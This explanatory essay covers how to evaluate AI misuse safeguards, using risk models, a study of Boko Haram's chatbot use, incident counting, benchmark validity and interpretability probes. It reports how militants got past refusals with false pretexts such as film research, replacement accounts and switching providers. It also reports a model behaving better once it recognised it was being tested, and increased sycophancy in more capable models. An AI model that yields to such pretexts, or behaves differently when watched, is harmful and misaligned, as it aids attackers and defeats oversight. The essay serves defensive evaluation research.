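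The estimate also assumes that attempts are independent. Expected deaths are an average, so they don't change merely because successes tend to occur together. But if one attempt alters another's chance of success, for example because the first attacker publishes instructions, the success curves are wrong.

A more serious problem is that the model lets AI change an attempt's chance of success but keeps the number of attempts fixed. People may be more willing to try something that has become easier. In the worked example, if the protected AI raised attempts from 10 to 15 a year, uplift would be 84.5 instead of 50.2. Guessing a high number of attempts doesn't fully solve this, since using 15 both with and without AI would give an estimate of only about 75.

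In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different cyberattacks, using estimates from experts and from language models prompted to act as experts. In these models, AI can change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. None of these four factors was consistently the main reason for the increase in risk. This result is based on estimates rather than observed attacks, but it suggests that a model of success rates alone could miss much of the risk AI adds.

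The choice of baseline matters here too. If a free open-weight model gave attackers the same help, the uplift in the worked example would be zero both before and after the developer added its safeguard.

### When a rough estimate is better than none

Clymer and colleagues say they use a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model, but they advise caution when the conclusion is sensitive to the details.

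That reply is convincing when the developer is comparing safeguards. The number of attempts and the damage per success scale every result by the same factor, so they don't affect the share of uplift a safeguard removes. The two-month safeguard removes 51% and a six-month safeguard removes 80%, whether there are 10 attempts a year or 1,000. The developer can therefore choose between them without knowing how many terrorists there are, as long as the choice doesn't affect how many people try. It still needs to know how patient attackers are, because the two-month safeguard would remove only 22% if they all put in a year.

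The reply is much weaker for judging whether risk is below a fixed limit, because errors in the estimate don't cancel. If the true number of attempts could be ten times higher or lower than the estimate, the uplift of 50 could be anything from 5 to 500. A limit of 75 is well inside that range, so the model isn't precise enough to base the release decision on.

Estimates for real threats are at least this uncertain. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a similar model to estimate the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic. In the model, this chance rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% if AI gives substantial help with both laboratory work and planning and nobody adds safeguards. The 90% range for the second figure runs from 0.15%, the central estimate without that help, to 13%. Eleven reviewers gave broadly similar answers, but their ranges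 widened with each step towards harm, from a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to carry out an attack to 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

Experts can also estimate the effect of safeguards directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% with countermeasures. By these estimates, the countermeasures would remove almost 90% of the added risk, but they included making DNA suppliers check their customers and orders, as well as keeping model weights private and preventing jailbreaks. We can't tell how much of the reduction the experts would credit to the AI safeguards alone.

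When the ranges are wide, evaluators can choose cautious values, but the caution compounds. Doubling the estimated attempts, damage and chance of success makes the risk estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly conservative evaluations will "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

A rough model can also be worse than none if a company uses it to justify a release that it would otherwise have delayed. Without an estimate, the company might have limited the AI to vetted customers until it knew more. The company also has a financial interest in a low estimate, and it can get one by adjusting inputs that nobody can check. Publishing the model helps, because critics can put in their own numbers and see which ones change the decision. Clymer and colleagues have put an interactive version of their model online, and so has Righetti.

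Checking the estimates against experience would be better still, but successful attacks are too rare to provide much. In the worked example, the chance of ten years without a successful attack is about 50% with the safeguard and 30% without it, so ten such years would be only weak evidence that the safeguard worked.

Cyberattacks are common enough to provide a better test. But Murray and colleagues found that attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often stay quiet to protect their reputations. Without a count of failed attempts, an evaluator can't calculate a success rate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

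## Learning from misuse that got through

Real cases of misuse can replace some of the guesses in a risk model, such as those about how skilled attackers are and how long they keep trying. Researchers seldom get to question the people involved, but Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge, did so in northeast Nigeria. Her study *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, published in July 2026, describes how the terrorist group Boko Haram used commercial chatbots. Boko Haram has two rival factions, JAS and ISWAP, and ISWAP is part of the Islamic State (ISIS) network.

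### What former Boko Haram members reported

According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists.

The interviewees said that foreign operatives had trained selected commanders to use chatbots from about 2023. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a session where dozens of members gathered around a big screen. The trainers brought laptops with encryption software already installed. Both factions then set up AI units. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that each unit had between five and 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves, so they sent questions to a commander or the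 unit, who asked the chatbots and passed on the answers.

The units used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They asked for help planning attacks, repairing weapons, identifying captured equipment and designing explosive devices, and later for help working out what had gone wrong. Any filter would have classified some of the requests as harmless. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former ISWAP member recalls that fighters facing a defensive trench used AI to learn how to jump it on motorcycles.

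The chatbots sometimes refused, but one interviewee called the restrictions "manageable rather than prohibitive". Trained users gave a false reason for asking, such as research for a film, or got help from the foreign trainers. If a company suspended an account, they used another, and if one company's model refused, they tried a different company's.

Safeguard tests rarely include attackers like these. The safety case in the previous section covered novices with less than $30,000, while Boko Haram had coaches, paid subscriptions and people whose job was to query chatbots. An account ban that would delay a lone novice for days might delay a group like this for a few minutes. Juelich therefore wants developers to test safeguards against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep trying.

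### How far to trust the interviews

Published accounts disagree about when the interviews took place. The best evidence is Juelich's own account in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), which dates her interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts them in 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) says the latest took place in mid-2025, and the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says 2025 and 2026. The earlier dates are probably those of the AI use itself, which eNCA places in 2023 and 2024, with one member able to describe 2025.

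Most interviewees were therefore recalling events from about six months to three years earlier. People will probably remember that a chatbot helped them with a bomb, but they are less likely to remember which version they used, how they worded the request or how many times it refused. A developer would need those details to find out which safeguard had failed.

The 27 aren't a random sample of members either. Juelich told France 24 that her access depended on almost a decade of work on the group and a lot of trust-building. She could speak only to people who had survived, left and agreed to talk, which could skew the accounts she heard. For example, the former member who told the motorcycle story described a success, in which the fighters could clear the trench after repeated practice. But The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18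 fighters died in training and eight made the jump.

The study also has no logs of the chats, so outsiders can't check whether the answers were correct or dangerous. One former commander said that AI's advice on chemicals had made the group's explosions bigger. In The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a Google spokesman replied that the company's experts had reviewed the work and found the responses too vague to result in misuse. Both claims could be true if the advice on chemicals came from another company's chatbot.

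It's even harder to say how much AI added, because there was no comparison group. The foreign contacts who taught Boko Haram to use chatbots belonged to networks that also spread weapons skills, so the trainers themselves may have helped improve the bombs. Another former fighter said AI had taught the group to send 20 fighters instead of 200, but he also said that 60 of the 200 had died, and the group might have learned the same lesson from those losses. HSToday notes that the study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International treats the accounts as evidence of uplift, but interviews without a comparison group can't support that conclusion.

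AI companies say their safeguards have improved since 2024. ASIS International calls this debatable, citing a study by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that found companies' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. However, a company could weaken its commitments while improving its filters. AISI's finding that one model took 40 times as much effort to break as an earlier one is more relevant, but it concerned biological misuse. Neither source shows whether the tricks Boko Haram used in 2024 would still get answers about explosives, which testers could check by trying them.

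These weaknesses matter much less for the study's central finding. Members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, described getting past safeguards in similar ways. That is good evidence that an organised group could get past them in 2023 and 2024. It also corrects researchers' earlier view, based largely on what jihadist groups posted online, that these groups used AI mainly for propaganda. But we can't use the interviews to estimate how often safeguards failed or how many other groups tried to get past them.

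### Other records of misuse

Other records cover more cases in less depth, and each leaves out a different set of cases.

| Record | Cases it tends to include | Cases it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Those that journalists report | Those that nobody made public |
| Developers' threat reports | Those a company detected and chose to publish | Undetected misuse, and misuse of other companies' models |
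| Police and court records | Those that led to an investigation or a trial | Unsolved cases, and cases where nobody examined the chats |
| Warnings from security agencies | Attacks that victims or security firms noticed | Attacks that nobody noticed or reported |
| Monitoring of extremist channels | People who discuss AI where researchers can see them | People who keep quiet |

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor rely heavily on news stories. Police records can be more detailed, but DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) notes that security agencies often don't release information about how attackers used AI. An expert told a UK parliamentary inquiry that court filings increasingly contain chat logs in which suspects ask for bomb-making instructions or justifications for an attack.

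Several of these records suggest that misuse is increasing. Analysts at the publication Militant Wire found a notable rise during 2025 in cases where extremists used AI to plan, research and prepare attacks. In November 2026 CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

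The cases in such records differ greatly in what AI contributed. DW mentions a 16-year-old in Finland who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help before stabbing classmates, and the man suspected of starting the Pacific Palisades fire in California, who had used ChatGPT to generate pictures of burning cities. Neither detail shows that the harm depended on AI. A count of "incidents involving AI" may group these cases with one in which a chatbot explained how to build a weapon.

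### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of successful misuses of AI can rise even as the success rate falls. Suppose a database lists 30 successful misuses in one year and 60 in the next, and people made 1 million attempts in the first year and 4 million in the second. Successes fell from 30 to 15 per million attempts, so the higher count alone doesn't show that safeguards failed.

The rate and the total don't contradict each other, because the rate is used to judge whether safeguards got better and the total to judge whether society is safer. But the rate depends on the number of attempts, which is rarely known. If attempts had risen only to 1.5 million, the rate would have gone up to 40 per million, so the same 60 incidents could mean that safeguards improved or got worse.

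A company can count suspicious requests on its own service, but it can't see requests to its rivals, and nobody receives logs from a model running on someone's own computer. Even on its own service, a company may not be able to tell whether a question comes from a terrorist or a novelist.

Counting attempts also misleads if a safeguard makes people try again. Suppose every misuser used to succeed on the first attempt, and with a new filter they all succeed on the fourth. The success rate per attempt falls by three quarters, although the filter has stopped nobody. Counting people would be better, but one person may have ten accounts, and many people in a unit like Boko Haram's may share one.

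Changes in reporting can produce a false trend too. If there were 300 incidents each year, and journalists uncovered 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, the database would again show 30 and 60. Growth in AI use has a similar effect. If the share of people who use chatbots rises from 10% to 50%, we should expect about five times as many plotters to have used one, even if it didn't help them. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that he expects more attacks to involve AI, but doesn't think AI will necessarily cause many more attacks. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also doubts that AI will transform terrorism overnight, but expects it to make planning and recruitment easier.

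Successful prevention leaves little trace. The public record shows the same ten failures whether a safeguard stops 990 of 1,000 attackers or none of ten. The company with the better safeguard may have logs of the refusals, but it usually can't tell which people would have caused harm.

Researchers can estimate some of what is missing by comparing independent lists. Suppose police know of 40 incidents, AI companies know of 30, and six appear on both lists. The companies found six of the 40 police cases, or 15%. If they found the same share of all incidents, there were 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200 in total, although the two lists together contain only 64. This method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. If police often tell the companies about their cases, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

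Someone would have to see both lists to compare them. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert interviewed by the Washington Examiner, proposes a centre where government officials with security clearance and representatives of AI companies could share such information. Currently, the companies have the suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies have classified reports, and researchers like Juelich have interviews.

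An evaluator can also avoid part of the problem by counting all attacks of a given type, with or without AI, and investigating a random sample to see what AI contributed. This takes more work than collecting news stories about AI, but the number of attacks wouldn't change just because more people use chatbots.

### How to diagnose a failure

Investigators have to examine individual cases to learn what to fix, because even a perfect count of incidents wouldn't show that. They first need to check whether the AI gave the person anything useful. If it didn't, there may be no safeguard failure to explain. Otherwise, they can look for five kinds of failure.

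| Failure | Evidence that identifies it | Research it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard present | The system had no relevant safeguard, or the user had removed it | Safeguards that survive removal attempts, or that are cheap enough for more developers to install |
| Harm not covered | The same version answers the request when someone asks plainly | Studies of what misusers ask for, and of harmful requests that look ordinary |
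| Safeguard bypassed | The same version refuses the plain request but answers the disguised one | Resistance to jailbreaks, and monitoring across conversations and accounts |
| Enforced too late | The company intervened only after the person had the useful answer | Faster detection, and better rules for when to alert police |
| Displacement | One system refused, and the same person got the help from another | Measurement of switching, shared warnings between companies, and defences outside the model |

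Investigators would first find out which version of which system the person used and which safeguards were on. They would then give that version the same request, first in plain terms and then in the person's own words. They should repeat each request many times, because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. These tests require the old version, so developers who want to learn from failures have to keep copies of retired models and filters.

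Next, investigators would put the refusals, answers, warnings and bans in chronological order. In GAO's covert test, for example, one company suspended the account only after testing had ended. Timing also matters in British Columbia's planned lawsuit against OpenAI, which the province accuses of failing to report violent ChatGPT activity by an 18-year-old who later committed a mass shooting at a school. Investigators would need to know when the company noticed the activity, what it knew by then, and whether a report could have reached police in time.

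Displacement is harder to identify because the evidence is split between companies. The first company sees its system refuse a request and the person stop asking, which looks like success, while the second sees a request that its system fulfilled. Police who seize the person's computer may be able to connect the two. Investigators should then also ask why the second system helped. It may have had no safeguard, or one that didn't cover the harm.

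Tech Against Terrorism, a counterterrorism nonprofit, ran a test that helps separate missing coverage from bypasses. According to DW, its researchers sent more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models. They got usable information 32% of the time, or 42% when they said it was for research. (The 32% is a share of requests, although DW also says that about a third of chatbots might help extremists.) So the success rate without the research excuse was about three quarters of the rate with it. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons or getting firearms.

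This pattern suggests that many models had worse coverage of some harms than of others. If so, training models to see through false excuses would fix only part of the problem. But some of the original requests may already have been indirect, which would make the test overstate the gap in coverage. The researchers could check by making each request as plainly as possible.

The misuse Boko Haram members described seems to involve several kinds of failure. A filter for dangerous content wouldn't cover motorcycle jumps, and probably shouldn't, because it would also block stunt riders. Saying the request was for a film was a bypass if the same model refused the plain question. Moving to another company's model after a refusal was displacement. When members replaced suspended accounts, the companies had enforced their rules but failed to keep the same people out. Without the chat logs, nobody can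 say which failure was most common, so a funder can't use the study to work out which kind of research would have helped most.

### Measuring displacement

Boko Haram could switch chatbots easily because it already had accounts with several companies. The New York Times reports that members used the chatbots interchangeably. Steph Guerra, a researcher at RAND quoted by ADF Magazine, writes that cutting off access to materials and information may disrupt a lone individual with few resources, but that a well-funded group is harder to disrupt. A safeguard that stops a lone individual may therefore only lead a well-funded group to use another chatbot.

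Companies could measure some of this redirection when one of them changes its safeguards. Suppose company A tightens a filter and begins to refuse 1,000 requests a week that it used to answer. At company B, requests of the same kind rise from 400 to 1,000 a week. Similar requests that A's filter doesn't affect rise by 10% at B, so B could have expected about 440 even without A's change. That leaves 560 extra requests, so as many as 56% of the 1,000 that A blocked may have moved to B.

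If B refuses half of those 560, only 280 get an answer, so A's filter still keeps up to 720 of the original 1,000 from getting one. The true number may be lower, because some people will have gone to a third company or downloaded a model. B may also have counted some people more than once because they asked repeatedly. For a better estimate, the companies would have to match people across services, which would seriously intrude on the privacy of everyone who had done nothing wrong.

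A safeguard on one company's model can reduce harm even if every attacker switches to another company's model, as long as that model is less useful to them. Suppose attackers succeed 5% of the time without AI, 7% with the least protected model and 10% with the most capable one. If the most capable model became impossible to misuse and every attacker switched to the least protected one, their success rate would fall from 10% to 7%, removing three of the five percentage points that AI had added. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one", meaning the AI company with the weakest safeguards. That would be true if switching took no effort or expense and every company's model were equally useful to an attacker.

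The benefit would shrink if the least protected model improved, so a developer has to keep testing its competitors' models as well as its own to know how much its safeguards achieve.

### Open-weight models and filtered training data

Open-weight models are an obvious place for blocked misusers to go, since nobody can ban them from a model on their own computer. The NCSC found that the attackers behind the rise in autumn 2026 used automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Resold access gets around a company's checks on who its customers are, so better identity checks might help there. They wouldn't affect downloaded models, where a user who has stripped out the refusal training faces no safeguard.

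Data filtering is one of the few safeguards that a developer can build into a model before releasing its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), whose team included AISI researchers, removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

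The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models further on biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times as much as earlier methods had withstood. However, the models could still use dangerous information included in the prompt, which a misuser could supply by connecting the model to a search tool.

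In its 2026 work on data filtering, AISI reached a similar but more cautious conclusion, that developers can remove one kind of knowledge and leave the rest, but a determined person may be able to restore what was removed. The 2025 team tried no more than 300 million tokens, so its results don't show what a better-funded attacker could do. Larger models may also behave differently from the small ones in the experiment.

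Even a permanent filter would do little against dual-use requests. Boko Haram asked about vehicle repair, small-unit tactics and captured weapons, and a developer couldn't remove all of that knowledge without making the model worse for mechanics, historians and many others. But some former members said they were open to mass-casualty weapons, and filtering out dangerous biology could matter more if the group ever pursued them.

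### Testing Casper's prediction

Stephen Casper, who also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, predicted in 2026 that a major incident would come from a system without the best safeguards. If he is right, improving the best safeguards may do less good than extending ordinary ones to more systems.

The prediction could easily come true even if the best safeguards were useless, because most systems don't have them. Suppose the best-protected systems receive 30% of serious attempts at misuse, and all systems are otherwise equally useful to attackers. The chance that the next major incident comes from some other system is then:

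| Effect of the best safeguards | Chance that Casper is right |
|---|---|
| No effect | 70% |
| Halve the chance of success | 82% |
| Cut the chance of success by 90% | 96% |

We would learn much more about how well safeguards work if Casper is wrong and the incident comes from one of the best-protected systems. An incident there is about seven times as likely if safeguards are useless (30%) as if they are excellent (4%). An incident from a less protected system would tell us less, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely with excellent safeguards (96%) as with useless ones (70%).

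The cases so far don't settle the matter. Boko Haram used ChatGPT and Claude, whose developers also made the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in 2026. But it used four other chatbots too, and the events its members described happened before Casper's prediction. The shooter in British Columbia used ChatGPT, but it isn't clear that the chatbot helped with the attack. When AI agents inside OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, nobody was deliberately misusing them, so that case may not count.

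For a fair test, someone would have to say in advance how much harm makes an incident "major", what role the AI must play, and which systems have the best safeguards against each kind of harm. FAR.AI's ranking could supply the list for chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Investigators would also have to identify the system the attacker used and publish its name, which security agencies often don't do.

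They should also look for earlier refusals. If the attacker first tried a well-protected system and then got the same help elsewhere, Casper would be right about where the incident came from, but the best safeguards would have done nothing to prevent it.

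## Judging a line of research

A developer who finds out why one safeguard failed may learn what to repair. But Verdon's complaint was about AI safety research as a whole, and funders also have to judge whole lines of research, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). A line of research may include hundreds of papers, many of which never lead to a safeguard that anyone can test.

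An evaluator can start with three questions. Do the researchers' measures of success track safety, or only how capable the models are? Do their methods beat simpler ones at a practical task? And did anyone adopt the methods who would not have had them soon without this research?

### Telling safety apart from general ability

Companies release more capable models every few months, and those models do better on most tests. If a test of truthfulness mainly measures knowledge, scores will go up every year even if nobody does any safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduces a check for this. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as progress on safety.

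They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of the 12 benchmarks that varies most between models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. A model's ability score is its value on this component. For example, a large Mixtral model scored 4.85 and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

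Finally, they ranked the models by ability and by their results on a safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. If no models tie, the formula is:

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100% and reversed rankings −100%.

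Ren and colleagues repeated this for dozens of safety benchmarks, scoring each so that a higher number meant a safer model:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
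| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withholds harmful answers despite a jailbreak | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with ability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a bigger model.

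A model scores well on ETHICS by knowing which actions people consider wrong, and more capable models know more about this. But they were also more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. For misuse, the jailbreak result matters most because it suggests, as Davies also argues, that models don't automatically become more resistant to jailbreaks as they become more capable.

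A low correlation with ability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. If researchers scored models by tossing coins, the scores would have almost no correlation with ability or safety. The estimates are also rough. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, but with 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0% to 70%.

### When a safety gain comes from scale

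One reply is that safety gains still matter when they come from scale. If a more capable model gives fewer people false information about their medicines, the people who would otherwise have been misinformed are better off, whatever caused the improvement.

Ren and colleagues accept that such properties can be real and valuable, but they argue that researchers are needed more on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy. If the next generation of models will largely fix a problem, fixing it today brings the benefit forward by a year or so. This is a good argument about priorities, though a year of false medical information could do a lot of harm, and a past correlation doesn't guarantee that the next model will fix anything.

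They also point out that a gain from scale may not lower total risk. The increase in ability that makes a model more truthful also gives it more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. A company that reports only the gain in truthfulness can make a more dangerous model look safer.

A benchmark that fails the check may still be useful for comparing two techniques on one model. Take calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose model A is 60% confident in every answer and gets 60% right, while model B is 99% confident and gets 95% right. A is perfectly calibrated and B is overconfident. A common measure called the Brier score averages the squared gap between the confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better:

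- For A, it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- For B, it is 0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.99² ≈ 0.049.

B gets the better score because it is more accurate, even though it is worse calibrated. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with Brier scores but only a 20.1% correlation with a measure of calibration error alone. If a single model's Brier score improved while its accuracy stayed the same, that would be evidence of better calibration.

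Researchers could therefore keep using such benchmarks and agree to compare only techniques applied to the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this would last, because people ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite BBQ, a test of social bias. Its creators included some questions with clear answers to compare with the ambiguous ones, yet developers such as Google DeepMind have reported results on the clear questions as a measure of safety. Those results had a 76.8% correlation with ability.

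### Later tests of the benchmarks

Anyone can repeat the check on newer models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did something similar with 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They dropped eight benchmarks for problems such as scores that barely differed between models. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with ability, positively or negatively, than with one another. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024, so it wasn't limited to the older models that Ren and colleagues studied.

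Refusal was an exception. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, and their ability did not fully explain either tendency.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's scoring method predicted its results better than its intended subject did. Benchmarks in which an AI judge marked written answers tended to rank models in a similar order, even when the benchmarks covered different subjects. A developer might therefore improve several "safety" scores at once by training a model to write in a style that AI judges score highly.

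A single safety score would also hide differences between kinds of safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found three separate abilities, which together explained 77% of the variation. A single ability explained only 47%.

Sometimes the scoring rule is at fault. In R-Judge, a benchmark for AI agents, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that five of the 21 models they tested scored lower than this,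 although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. With seven models, R-Judge and another safety benchmark had a correlation of −64%, which looked like a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 2%.

These problems extend beyond safety. An Oxford-led review (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, so many reported improvements could be due to chance. Roughly half tested abstract qualities such as "harmlessness" without a clear, agreed definition, and 38% reused material from earlier benchmarks or exams, which models may have memorised.

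A line of research whose only evidence is a rising benchmark score should therefore get little credit until someone has checked what the score measures. This check needn't take much work. Desai and colleagues published all their models' answers, so anyone creating a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results with those answers.

### Sparse autoencoders and a simpler rival

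A method can do well on a valid measure of safety and still not be worth using, because a simpler method might work just as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran into this problem with sparse autoencoders.

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to one concept, such as French text or deception, so people could see which concepts a model was using.

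Because nobody had a list of the true concepts to compare the entries with, researchers measured how accurately they could rebuild the activations from a small number of entries. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that this measure can be misleading. They made artificial data with known features, and three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

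In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test, which was to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including some with jailbreaks. They compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests.

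The team trained both detectors on about 4,000 requests, then tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They had expected the autoencoders to do better on the unfamiliar requests, because a detector built from a few real concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar requests. It scored 0.999, meaning it would rate a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one 99.9% of the time. A detector using one dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 entries it could, but did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar requests. Further training the autoencoders on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

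The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. By looking at the autoencoders' dictionary entries, they had noticed that only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have succeeded by detecting question marks. They fixed the data, which also helped the probe.

A commenter raised the deeper objection that the test started with a human idea, harmful intent, and plenty of labelled examples. Linear probes are made for that situation, while autoencoders are supposed to find concepts that nobody has labelled. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued that autoencoders could help when labels are impossible to get. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues had used them to stop a classifier from relying on people's gender without examples labelled by gender. But he acknowledged that a simple method of deleting words did well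 on the same task.

These objections show that the test can't settle whether autoencoders are useful for discovery. They don't change the result for detecting misuse, where developers usually do have labelled examples. Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, but they did not call it useless.

Other evidence supported the same conclusion. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods matched or beat autoencoders on most tasks they tried. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, members of that team say they were repeatedly misled by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong alternative. The two groups share some members, so their results aren't fully independent. But these researchers had wanted autoencoders to do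 better, which makes the negative results more credible.

### How the simpler method did in practice

Linear probes and similar probes have since gone into use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind deployed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe reuses activations the model has already produced, so it takes far less compute to run than a second language model that reads every request. The researchers got the fewest errors when the probe classified the clear cases and a language model classified the roughly 8% that were uncertain.

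However, the near-perfect score from 2025 didn't generalize. Probes trained on short requests failed on very long ones until the team redesigned them, and even the new designs didn't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them. In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues wrote in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that probes were still not widely adopted because of problems with accuracy, running costs and locating the harmful part of a conversation.

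Probes therefore compared well with autoencoders but did not solve the problem of misuse. Developers can choose between methods by testing them against each other, but even the best one may stop few determined attackers.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2025 that he had given up hope of fully reverse-engineering AI models. That December, the team set out a new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They thought they had wasted much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations, because nobody knew what level of accuracy would make the autoencoders useful, and that they had learned far more from practical tasks.

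They now recommend choosing a task that can be tested on today's models and where success would be evidence of progress towards a real safety goal. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. They should usually drop an open-ended project if it hasn't helped with such a task after a set time. The team aims for a first sign of success within two weeks.

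*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the misaligned behaviour returned in about 8% of cases. Interpretability had helped reveal behaviour that ordinary testing missed, and autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

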